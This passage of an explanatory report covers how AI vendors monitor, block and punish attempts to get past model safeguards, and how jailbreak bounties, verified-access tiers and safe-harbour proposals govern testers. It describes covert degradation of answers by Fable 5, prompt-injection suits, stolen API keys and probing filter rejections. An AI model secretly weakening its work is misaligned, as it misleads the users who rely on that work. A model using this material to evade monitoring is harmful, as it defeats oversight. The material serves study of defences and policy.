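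OpenAI and Anthropic have designed systems to reduce this gap. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company's existing safeguards for these customers evaluated each interaction separately. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps control of the stored content or the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversation unless the customer shares it. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

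Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's 30-day rule, before Anthropic announced its own system of customer-held logs. Anthropic's system also looks for signs of stolen credentials, and a bank whose key has been leaked has good reason to investigate a flag. A company that is trying to bypass the safeguards itself lacks that incentive, and under either system it may hold the records needed to prove what happened.

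OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the no-storage option for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then retain and read conversations that its classifiers flag. But it must first notify the customer in writing, which gives a dishonest customer time to stop or move elsewhere.

### Cloud platforms, resellers and privacy rules

A model developer may not hold the records of customers who use its models through a cloud platform. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, Anthropic requires data to be retained for its strongest models, but the data stays with the cloud provider. Evidence of a pattern that spans direct and cloud customers is therefore split between several sets of records, and combining them depends on what the companies can share.

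Unauthorised resellers can mix many customers' requests in one account, so a reviewer may see a student's homework next to a cyberattack and wrongly conclude that one person sent both. Resellers can also hide who owns them. Anthropic believes the Chinese lab MiniMax ran one through a shell company with no obvious connection to the lab.

Privacy and confidentiality rules also limit who may look at the evidence. Anthropic's customers in regulated industries told the company that their own trained staff had to review material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. For Azure customers in the European Economic Area, Microsoft uses reviewers based there. It stores prompts in the customer's region, and reviewers can retrieve only flagged records, using individual request numbers. These are sensible protections against staff browsing private conversations, but they also make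 it harder for reviewers to find the harmless-looking, unflagged requests that connect two suspicious ones. Automated systems therefore have to make more of those connections.

### Attackers who use several vendors

No vendor can see what its users do with another company's model. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its account of the espionage campaign. The operators of the dating apps used Claude for conversations, a second company's model to suggest replies to paid workers, and an image model for profile pictures, so each vendor saw only part of the deception.

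Companies can make up for some of this by sharing what they find. Anthropic gave details of the dating operation to the other AI companies and told Apple and Google how the apps had avoided detection in their stores. It also publishes domain names and network addresses linked to some operations so other companies can search their own records. These searches work best when attackers reuse infrastructure. Sharing full conversations would reveal more but would also spread the private data of victims and ordinary users.

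Attackers can respond to one vendor's safeguards by switching to another vendor's model. Anthropic reports that researchers at Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity abilities and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and an American rival's model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. The rival would have seen this as a new campaign because it lacked Anthropic's knowledge of what the same people had tried before.

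## Acting on a violation: blocks, bans, appeals and lawsuits

When a vendor detects an attempt to get past a safeguard, its mildest responses affect one request and don't require proof that anyone did anything wrong. In the most severe responses, the vendor can cut a company off from a model it depends on or take a person to court, so it needs much better evidence.

| Response, mildest first | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
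|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops a harmful answer without judging the user | Most blocked requests are harmless |
| Fallback | Honest users still get an answer | The weaker model may also help an attacker |
| Warning | Corrects careless users and makes a repeat easier to treat as deliberate | Alerts a real attacker |
| Throttling | Slows down programs that retry until something works | Slows down legitimate software too |
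| Suspension | Stops the activity during an investigation and is easy to reverse | Can halt a customer's business |
| Ban | Removes someone who is likely to continue | A determined person opens another account |
| Report to authorities | Police can identify and arrest people | Exposes private conversations, and mistakes are hard to undo |
| Lawsuit | Courts can order the seizure of websites and make others hand over evidence | Slow and expensive |

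On its Azure cloud service, Microsoft usually gives customers a chance to explain or fix the abuse before it considers suspending them, but not if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. Giving them that chance suits business customers, because the offending prompts may come from one of thousands of people using the customer's product. Google notifies users when it confirms a violation. If they repeat it, Google may restrict their whole Google account, not only their use of its AI products. Many people keep their email and photos in that account, so restricting all of it over a jailbreak seems excessive unless the jailbreak caused serious harm.

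A warning helps only if the recipient can tell what to stop doing. OpenAI's 2024 emails about o1's hidden reasoning didn't make this clear to some users, who thought they had triggered one by typing "reasoning trace".

Sometimes the account's owner is the victim. When the Storm-2139 network generated prohibited images with stolen API keys, Microsoft cancelled and replaced the keys, and it believes the group would otherwise have continued after September 2024. Banning the customers would also have stopped the images, but it would have penalized the victims of the theft.

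Vendors mostly report people to the authorities for what they produce or do, not for bypassing safeguards. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic sent 5,005 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house for reports of child abuse (Anthropic, 2026). It had sent 613 in the previous six months. Anthropic had added classifiers to a system that previously only matched uploads against known images, so better detection may explain part of the increase.

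### Whether to tell the user

Anthropic's Fable 5, launched in June 2026, openly passed most blocked requests to a weaker model. It still answered requests for help developing advanced language models, but with hidden "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic defended this as a way to avoid helping the people most willing to break its rules. It had disclosed the practice in one paragraph on page 13 of a 319-page system card, AI Central's *Grounded* reported. Developers noticed within hours. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called it "appalling", and Anthropic apologised within two days.

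Anthropic had expected the restriction to affect about 0.03 percent of requests. But users couldn't tell which ones, so anyone who worked on language models and got a poor answer had reason to suspect that Anthropic had deliberately weakened it. A researcher comparing models could have published a low score for Fable 5 without knowing that Anthropic had caused it. Secretly weakening an answer is worse than refusing to give one, because the user may rely on the weakened answer.

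Visible safeguards are easier to probe, which is why Anthropic expected more false positives after the change. The Storm-2139 case suggests this concern is real. Microsoft alleges that the group's software recorded when Azure's filter rejected a prompt, and that this helped the group work out how to get past it. Honest developers need the same signal to learn why their product stopped working. A reasonable compromise is to tell users that a prompt was blocked and under which category, but not the score or the words that triggered the block.

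In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic also told users they could report mistakes through a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button in its apps or an appeal form for API requests. It kept the restriction but made it visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed that change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

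Vendors have a better reason to keep quiet about an investigation in progress, since a warning could prompt suspects to delete evidence or move to other accounts. That reason lasts only as long as the investigation, so it doesn't justify restricting someone's account for months without telling them why.

### What the ban figures can and cannot show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. The table combines the totals from its reports of January 2026, August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and February 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The percentages are calculated from these rounded totals.

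| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |

All three periods ended before Anthropic released Fable 5, so the figures can't show whether its stricter classifiers led to more bans.

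Anthropic doesn't break the totals down by reason, so outsiders can't tell how many people it banned for circumvention. Its latest report in the table mentions violations of its usage policy, its consumer and commercial terms, and its rules on supported regions. Someone who signed up from an unsupported country may be in the same total as someone who built a universal jailbreak. The two earlier reports mention only the usage policy, so some of the increase in late 2025 could come from a change in what Anthropic counted, although it doesn't say it changed anything.

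Anthropic's study of accounts banned for malicious cyber activity covered 832 accounts over a year. Even if the real number of such accounts was a hundred times higher, they would be a small share of the bans in the same period, so most banned accounts probably had little to do with sophisticated attacks.

The appeal figures don't measure how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In late 2025 it overturned 1,700 bans, or 0.12 percent of the total, but about 1.4 million bans were never appealed. If 1 percent of those were mistaken, that would be another 14,000 wrongful bans, roughly eight times as many as Anthropic overturned. The rate could also be much lower than 1 percent, because people who register accounts in bulk may not bother to appeal. And a rejected appeal doesn't prove that the ban was right, since Anthropic made both decisions.

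Critics have also read too much into these numbers. The Anthropic Verdict, a website hostile to the company, calculates that Anthropic did not restore 99.88 percent of banned accounts. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure includes accounts whose owners never appealed. No AI Lockout, a campaign against account closures, is more careful. It cites the 3.3 percent success rate as context and doesn't claim that every lockout follows the same process.

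A vendor could measure its error rate by having different reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans without seeing the original decisions. Publishing how often the reviewers disagreed with those decisions, with separate figures for circumvention, would be far more informative than publishing a larger total of bans.

European law has produced some additional reporting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025, but only for certain features of Claude.ai in the European Union, so its counts can't be used to explain the worldwide total. Anthropic also notes that the required templates don't always suit its service. Google's page on enforcing its generative AI policy describes the process but gives no numbers for restrictions or successful appeals.

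### Complaints about bans and appeals

Users complain more about how vendors ban people than about their right to do it. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Users Report Silent Account Restrictions With No Explanation* describes paying subscribers who found their accounts limited, with no email, no stated reason and no reply from support. It adds that OpenAI has faced similar complaints. These complaints give only the user's side, and a user may not know or may not mention what led to the restriction. But a user who isn't given a reason can't correct a misunderstanding and has to guess what to address in an appeal.

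*Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, an article on the developer site DEV, argues that a whole organisation can lose access to Claude, and that the appeal, the administrator's controls and the billing may lag behind the ban. The company could then be paying for a service it can't use and be unable to reach the settings it needs to fix the problem. When the evidence concerns one employee or one API key, a vendor should normally suspend that employee's account or that key first.

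Anthropic generally lets banned users request a review of the decision. Google puts an appeal link in the restriction notice, which makes the appeal easier to find for users who receive it. No AI Lockout wants every private appeal to lead to a genuine review, a reason and a way to regain access. It complains that public posts sometimes get a platform's attention when the ordinary appeal form doesn't. The demand for a reason seems fair, because a vendor can name the rule and the approximate date of the conduct without revealing how its classifiers work. Guaranteeing a way to regain access is harder to justify for someone who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital.

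### Suing for breach of contract

A customer who bypasses a safeguard in violation of the terms has broken a contract, so the vendor could in principle sue. It rarely has much reason to, because a jailbreak that produces, for example, a harmless poem causes the vendor almost no loss, and closing the account is quick and cheap.

A lawsuit makes more sense against a competitor. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI system for doctors, filed three suits accusing rivals of manipulating the system to obtain confidential information. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) against Pathway Medical combined a contract claim with claims under two federal statutes on hacking and circumvention.

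The lawsuits have produced few legal answers. OpenEvidence dropped its case against Pathway in October after Doximity, another defendant, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in its remaining litigation. Days later, it settled with Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

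In the remaining case, against Doximity, OpenEvidence claims that the company's engineers posed as doctors to make the system reveal proprietary code, according to *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection*. Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025 and accused OpenEvidence of using the courts to stifle competition. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) lists no ruling on that request in its coverage up to late November 2025.

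### Microsoft's suit over Storm-2139

Microsoft's lawsuit accused the defendants of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It also alleged racketeering, trademark violations, trespass and interference with its customers' contracts.

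Microsoft's complaint does not include a claim for breach of contract, even though it repeatedly refers to violations of the terms of use. This is probably because the defendants used other people's accounts and may never have accepted the terms themselves, which would make a contract claim weak.

Microsoft asked for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, a total of $500,000 to $6.25 million. Under the racketeering law, it asked for three times its losses. To avoid complicating a possible criminal case, it dropped its claims, at least for now, against a person it had identified in Illinois. In February 2025, Microsoft was preparing to refer suspects to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

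The group's online infrastructure was seized under a court order. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the operation with cutting off the group's revenue and limiting its ability to misuse AI. It reports arrests and prison sentences in other cases, but mentions no final judgment, damages or arrests in this one. Microsoft therefore achieved its most urgent aim, but the public record of the case is much less useful as a precedent, because the court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. These are early measures to prevent harm and don't finally decide whether the defendants broke the law.

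### Unauthorised access under the CFAA

A company suing under the CFAA has to show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access they had, and obtained information from it. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Microsoft's case fits these requirements fairly well, regardless of what the defendants typed once they had access. Its servers were open only to authenticated customers, the defendants allegedly entered with stolen keys, and its staff and lawyers spent months responding.

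An ordinary jailbreak is different, because the user logs in with their own account and sends text to a service offered for that purpose. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. By that reasoning, someone who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock has probably misused the service without exceeding their access. A vendor could answer that the safeguard puts some of the model's output off limits. This would be more convincing if the prompt extracted another customer's files than if it produced an answer from the model's general knowledge.

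The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a related question on 4 August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's assistant could shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon objected that it had not authorised this, and a lower court temporarily stopped the assistant from doing it. The appeals court lifted that order because it found that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It mattered that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The assistant sent screenshots from the customer's machine to Perplexity and got instructions back.

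This preliminary-injunction ruling concerned shopping, not jailbreaks. But if a person has an AI agent attack another company's chatbot from their own computer, a court applying the same reasoning would tend to treat that person, not the agent's developer, as the one who accessed the chatbot. The court left open whether the result would differ for agents that act more independently or connect directly to a website. It also left Amazon free to pursue other claims, including breach of its terms, Cooley notes.

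In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar take up a warning from 23 AI experts that it is unclear how the CFAA applies to services such as ChatGPT. This uncertainty has practical effects even if no vendor sues, because the threat of liability under a hacking law is more frightening than losing an account.

### Circumvention under section 1201

Vendors' terms and section 1201 both use the word "circumvent", but its meaning in the statute is narrower. A technological measure must "effectively control access" to a copyrighted work, meaning that a person normally has to supply information, such as a password, or apply some process to reach the work. Circumventing the measure means decrypting, bypassing or disabling it without the copyright owner's permission.

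The US Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) contains the fullest official discussion of how that section applies to jailbreaks. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, considered a request to exempt AI researchers from section 1201 and concluded that the section was unlikely to cover what they did. Filters, system prompts and safety training don't normally require users to supply a password or anything similar, and they let through a nearly unlimited variety of prompts. Even if these safeguards did count as access controls, the system appears to process a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. The Register found that the consequences of a jailbreak come from the vendor's terms of service, not from section 1201.

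The Register reached similar conclusions about opening a new account after a ban and changing network addresses to avoid rate limits. The office did not approve of evading bans, but considered it outside section 1201. Hacking the login system itself could violate that section. Adding seemingly random text to a prompt to get past the model's training came closest to traditional circumvention, but the Register doubted that this differed enough from a cleverly worded request.

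This is an agency's opinion, based on what it called a thin record, and it doesn't bind courts. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the office, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. It thought that tricking a model into revealing a system prompt it had been trained to keep secret would be circumvention. That example is somewhat persuasive because the prompt is a specific text the vendor is trying to protect, whereas an answer about chemistry isn't a copyrighted work stored in the model. But it doesn't overcome the Register's objection that the safeguard doesn't require anything like a key.

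Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* slightly overstates the case when it says that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate section 1201. The Register considered a violation unlikely on the evidence available, which is good news for users but does not rule one out.

Courts have ruled on related questions about bypassing technical controls. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that OpenAI had not circumvented an access control by ignoring robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid (Sookman, 2025). In another case, Reddit alleges that SerpApi and Perplexity got past SearchGuard, Google's technical protection for its search results, to extract Reddit's content. The court dismissed the section 1201 claim about tools that enable copying, along with claims under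 state law, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). It found the other section 1201 claims sufficient to proceed but has not yet found that anyone broke the law.

A robots.txt file is a request that a program can ignore, whereas Reddit describes SearchGuard as a barrier that the companies had to defeat. An AI classifier is more like a barrier, because it stops an answer. But a jailbreak usually gets the user a newly written answer, not access to an existing copyrighted work. Microsoft tried to address this problem by claiming copyright in the filtering software and alleging that the defendants reached parts of Azure's software that the filters would have blocked. That argument is weak if the defendants received only an image.

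Microsoft's argument about stolen keys has a different weakness. According to the US Copyright Office, most district courts don't treat unauthorised use of a valid password as circumvention, because the user has satisfied the access control instead of defeating it. Microsoft's other allegations include altered requests and undocumented interfaces, so its claim may not fail on this point. For someone who has only typed a manipulative prompt into their own account, the clearest legal risk is still a breach of the vendor's terms, and the most likely penalty is losing the account.

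## Permission for safety testers

Testing a safeguard means trying to get past it, which vendors' terms forbid without permission. Anthropic exempts people with "prior authorization" from its ban on jailbreaking, but its usage policy doesn't describe how to get it. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", but it can grant exceptions to particular partners after considering who they are, what they plan to do and how they will prevent harm. Each exception covers only the approved partner and use, and the only example OpenAI gives is national security work. Most testers therefore need a published programme that covers their planned work.

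A jailbreak bounty permits testers to attack a model's safeguards, whereas a verification programme relaxes the safeguards for verified users, such as a penetration tester who wants the model's help in breaking into a client's network with the client's consent. Anthropic tells members of its Cyber Verification Program that the usage policy "still applies in full". If a classifier blocks a verified tester's request, the tester still isn't allowed to jailbreak the model to get the answer.

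### Bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past its classifiers and produces detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other firms, hosts the programme. Testers have to apply, and those accepted get free access to Anthropic's latest model and classifiers under a separate model name, which they may use only for authorised attacks. The separate name should help with enforcement, since traffic under it comes from someone with permission.

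Testers must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic can indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit. Anthropic alone decides how much a jailbreak is worth, using an internal rubric.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer five biology questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) then made the programme ongoing, doubled the reward and changed the target to GPT-5.6. Applicants must have a ChatGPT account, give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA.

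OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, but jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of hostile text that hijacks someone else's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of ways to evade a ban or expose the model's hidden reasoning, although its usage policy forbids attempts to extract that reasoning. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. The need for a specific fix excludes many jailbreaks, which often exploit something basic about how models work.

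Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks, launched on HackerOne after the dispute over Fable 5, is much more open. According to Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other vendors.

| Programme | Who can take part | Jailbreaks covered | Confidentiality | Payment |
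|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Accepted applicants | Universal, biology | NDA, even after a fix | Up to $35,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber | Anyone | Cyber, in Fable 5 | No NDA; agree timing before publishing | None |
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | Universal, biology | NDA covering prompts, answers and findings | $50,000; less for partial success |
| OpenAI, public safety | Anyone who applies | None, apart from case-by-case exceptions | Not stated | Rewards, amounts not stated |

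Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic opened the cyber channel because of government pressure over Fable 5, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous, and the timing supports them. But cyber jailbreaks also differ in practice, because software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbreak reveals, whereas instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous after Anthropic fixes the jailbreak. That lasting danger is a good reason to keep the model's answers secret, but a weaker reason to stop a tester from ever describing a technique that no longer works.

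### Verified access for professionals

Since October 2026, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
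| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access goes through an identity check and describes their security work. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs outside proof, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and supplies a recent client reference or redacted report. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, which a classifier can't establish from a conversation. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access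 together with the US government.

Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A firm needs separate approval to work for clients, and Anthropic can remove a firm from the programme for doing so without that approval. Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data at every tier. Companies can assign access to one workspace or role, so a reviewer should check that a flagged request came from an approved workspace, not just that the company is a member.

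OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which governs who can use its Daybreak programme for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that Daybreak would have two tiers. Daybreak Blue includes GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, and Daybreak Red offers a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for validating exploits and for more advanced vulnerability research. Individuals and organisations can apply, but they may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

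OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes it a material breach for a business to give false information or fail to report changes. The customer must also compensate OpenAI for third parties' claims arising from prohibited use of the customer's credentials, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. These terms give an honest company a strong reason to control its staff's access. They will do little to deter a criminal who applies through a shell company, so OpenAI also checks a government ID and basic business information.

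Biologists need different programmes because cyber verification leaves the biology safeguards in place. R&D World reported in September that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was open by invitation to selected US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, life-science researchers can now apply, but the model is available only to vetted organisations and comes with 30-day data retention by default. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* considers institutions' biosafety and security controls and accepts only select institutions that already have a service agreement, which excludes independent biologists.

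With the vendor's cooperation, government testers can get information that no bounty program offers. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute could see each classifier's verdict while attacking GPT-5.6. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models that materially advance capabilities, according to Quartz (2026). Testers with this kind of access can find serious weaknesses before release, but it isn't available to outside researchers.

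### The case for a safe harbour

In all these programmes, the vendor decides who may test its safeguards and usually what testers may say afterwards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that vendors' terms and enforcement discourage useful research because researchers fear suspension or a lawsuit. It proposes that vendors voluntarily promise to protect good-faith researchers who have not been chosen for a programme.

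The proposal has a legal part, in which vendors promise not to sue researchers, and a technical part, which protects researchers' accounts. The technical part probably matters more in practice, since a vendor can end a study immediately by closing an account and rarely needs to go to court. The version on the Knight First Amendment Institute's site also requires researchers to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the vendor's business. Researchers would still be protected if their findings embarrassed the company.

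In a talk about the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that less prominent researchers worry about losing their accounts, which has happened at several companies, and about hurting their chances of getting a job there. Selective access programmes can widen the gap between these researchers and more prominent ones, because vendors choose who gets explicit permission. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, reports that none of the seven leading developers assessed offered comprehensive protection.

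Researchers could not get this protection from copyright law either. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt them from section 1201, after concluding that the section probably didn't cover jailbreaking. The refusal probably did researchers little harm, since an exemption would not have stopped a vendor from banning them, but it left them dependent on the vendors' goodwill.

HackerOne (2026) has since written a standard promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, that companies can adopt. CyberScoop says it builds on the US Department of Justice's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The promise also aims to cover research on AI safety and unintended behaviour, which might not count as security research.

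A company that adopts HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* authorises good-faith research and agrees not to take legal action over it. HackerOne's definition of this promise doesn't mention account closures. The promise also doesn't change which systems a programme covers, so it may not help a jailbreaker if the vendor has put jailbreaks out of scope.

Anthropic gives clearer protection to a researcher who finds a flaw in its login page than to one who finds a flaw in Claude's refusals. The HackerOne listing for an older disclosure programme, now closed, shows that Anthropic had adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for security research, but the field for the AI version is blank. In its current security bounty, Anthropic generally presumes that researchers who follow the policy are acting in good faith, but the policy excludes jailbreaks and gives an email address for reporting them.

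### The August 2026 disclosure proposal

In an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only Anthropic and OpenAI offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or have no such programme. SpaceXAI gives an email address for safety problems, which Barton-Cooper used in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, but the only response was an automated reply.

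Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Users can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is unlawful. Neither tool lets them describe the technique that produced the answer, and Google doesn't promise to act. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick fix for the bypass that Amazon reported partly supports this, although it also interrupted ordinary coding more often.

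They overstate when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to report a biological, chemical or nuclear jailbreak. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page linked to a public form for universal jailbreaks that reveal information about biological threats. But the page offers no payment and no assurance that Anthropic won't penalise the sender.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some vendors ignore reports because a record of a known weakness could help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible, but an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

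They ask vendors to make four changes now:

- Limit NDAs to harmful answers and full prompts, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a fixed period, and allow them to tell governments and other affected vendors.
- Publish the rubric for grading jailbreaks and, ideally, let an independent expert hear appeals.
- Accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm.
- Share jailbreak data and fixes with other vendors routinely.

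As a later step, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade reports. It would notify every affected vendor and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the vendors a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher publishes. Vendors would pay for the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks it received for each model and how long the fixes took. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, but it depends on vendors choosing to take part.

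The clearinghouse would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several vendors' models. A tester who submits one to a bounty may be unable to warn the other vendors, because the NDA doesn't clearly allow it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers ordinary security flaws, asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected AI company. There seems to be little reason to treat jailbreaks differently. However, the clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for all the major models, which would make it attractive to thieves.

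### Why vendors want control

Attackers also claim to be testers, as the espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 did. If a vendor promised not to ban anyone who was doing research, every suspended attacker could claim to be a researcher. The duties in Longpre and colleagues' proposal would help expose some of them, but often only after they had done harm.

Vendors could handle safety testing better by letting researchers register beforehand. A researcher would give a name, an account, a subject and a testing period, and the vendor could keep monitoring the account without treating each attempt as a violation. Nobody would need to judge the quality of the research in advance. Researchers who want to stay anonymous couldn't register, but they could still report what they found.

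Vendors also worry that published techniques spread, and the severity scale Anthropic drafted gives a higher score to a secret jailbreak once someone posts it. This worry supports delaying publication, but not the permanent secrecy Anthropic's biology bounty requires.

Too much secrecy can also drive researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has questioned why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may sell it instead.

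### An independent researcher finds a bypass

Suppose a programmer with an ordinary paid account, and no ties to a vendor or university, finds a prompt that gets past a hosted model's safeguards. Whichever vendor it is, the programmer would be sensible to stop once they have enough evidence to reproduce the problem, keep the prompt private and avoid collecting harmful answers. What the programmer is allowed to do next depends on the vendor and the kind of bypass.

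#### Under Anthropic's rules

If the programmer was trying to bypass the safeguard, they have probably already broken the usage policy, because they had no prior authorisation. Anthropic doesn't say whether its invitation to report cyber jailbreaks authorises the testing needed to find them. It would be unreasonable to punish someone for accepting that invitation, but Anthropic could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the policy.

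The programmer can report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5 through HackerOne, tell other affected vendors and agree a publication date with Anthropic. For a universal biology jailbreak, they can use the public form, if it is still open, or apply for the bounty. They should decide before signing the bounty's NDA whether they want to publish, since Anthropic could later refuse permission. For other jailbreaks, they can email Anthropic with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Joining the Cyber Verification Program wouldn't authorise further jailbreak attempts.

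#### Under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI forbids both unsolicited safety testing and bypassing its safeguards, and neither ban refers to intent. Its rules on training other models permit "model evaluation and benchmarking", but that probably doesn't override the ban on unsolicited safety testing.

If the bypass is a universal biology jailbreak, the programmer can apply to the private bounty and must sign the NDA to take part. If it hijacks another person's agent or exposes hidden reasoning, the public bounty covers it. Neither programme covers a cyber jailbreak unless OpenAI makes an exception. The programmer can ask for one, but OpenAI has published no assurance that it will overlook the testing.

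#### Under Google's rules

Google's terms forbid jailbreaking except in its own testing programmes. Its generative AI policy allows exceptions on scientific grounds, but Google decides whether to grant them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, a tester can report a harmful answer through the product but has no official channel for explaining the technique that produced it. Further testing from a personal account is also unusually risky, because repeated violations can lead Google to restrict the whole account.

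## Testing whether safeguards hold, and where the rules cannot reach

Testers who join a vendor's bounty usually give up the right to publish what they find, so comparing vendors depends on organisations that attack several companies' models and publish the results. These organisations measure different things. FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Gray Swan, a security company, measures how often a single attempt succeeds, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports how long its experts need to get past the safeguards. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, also counts how often they refuse harmless requests.

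### The cost of finding a jailbreak

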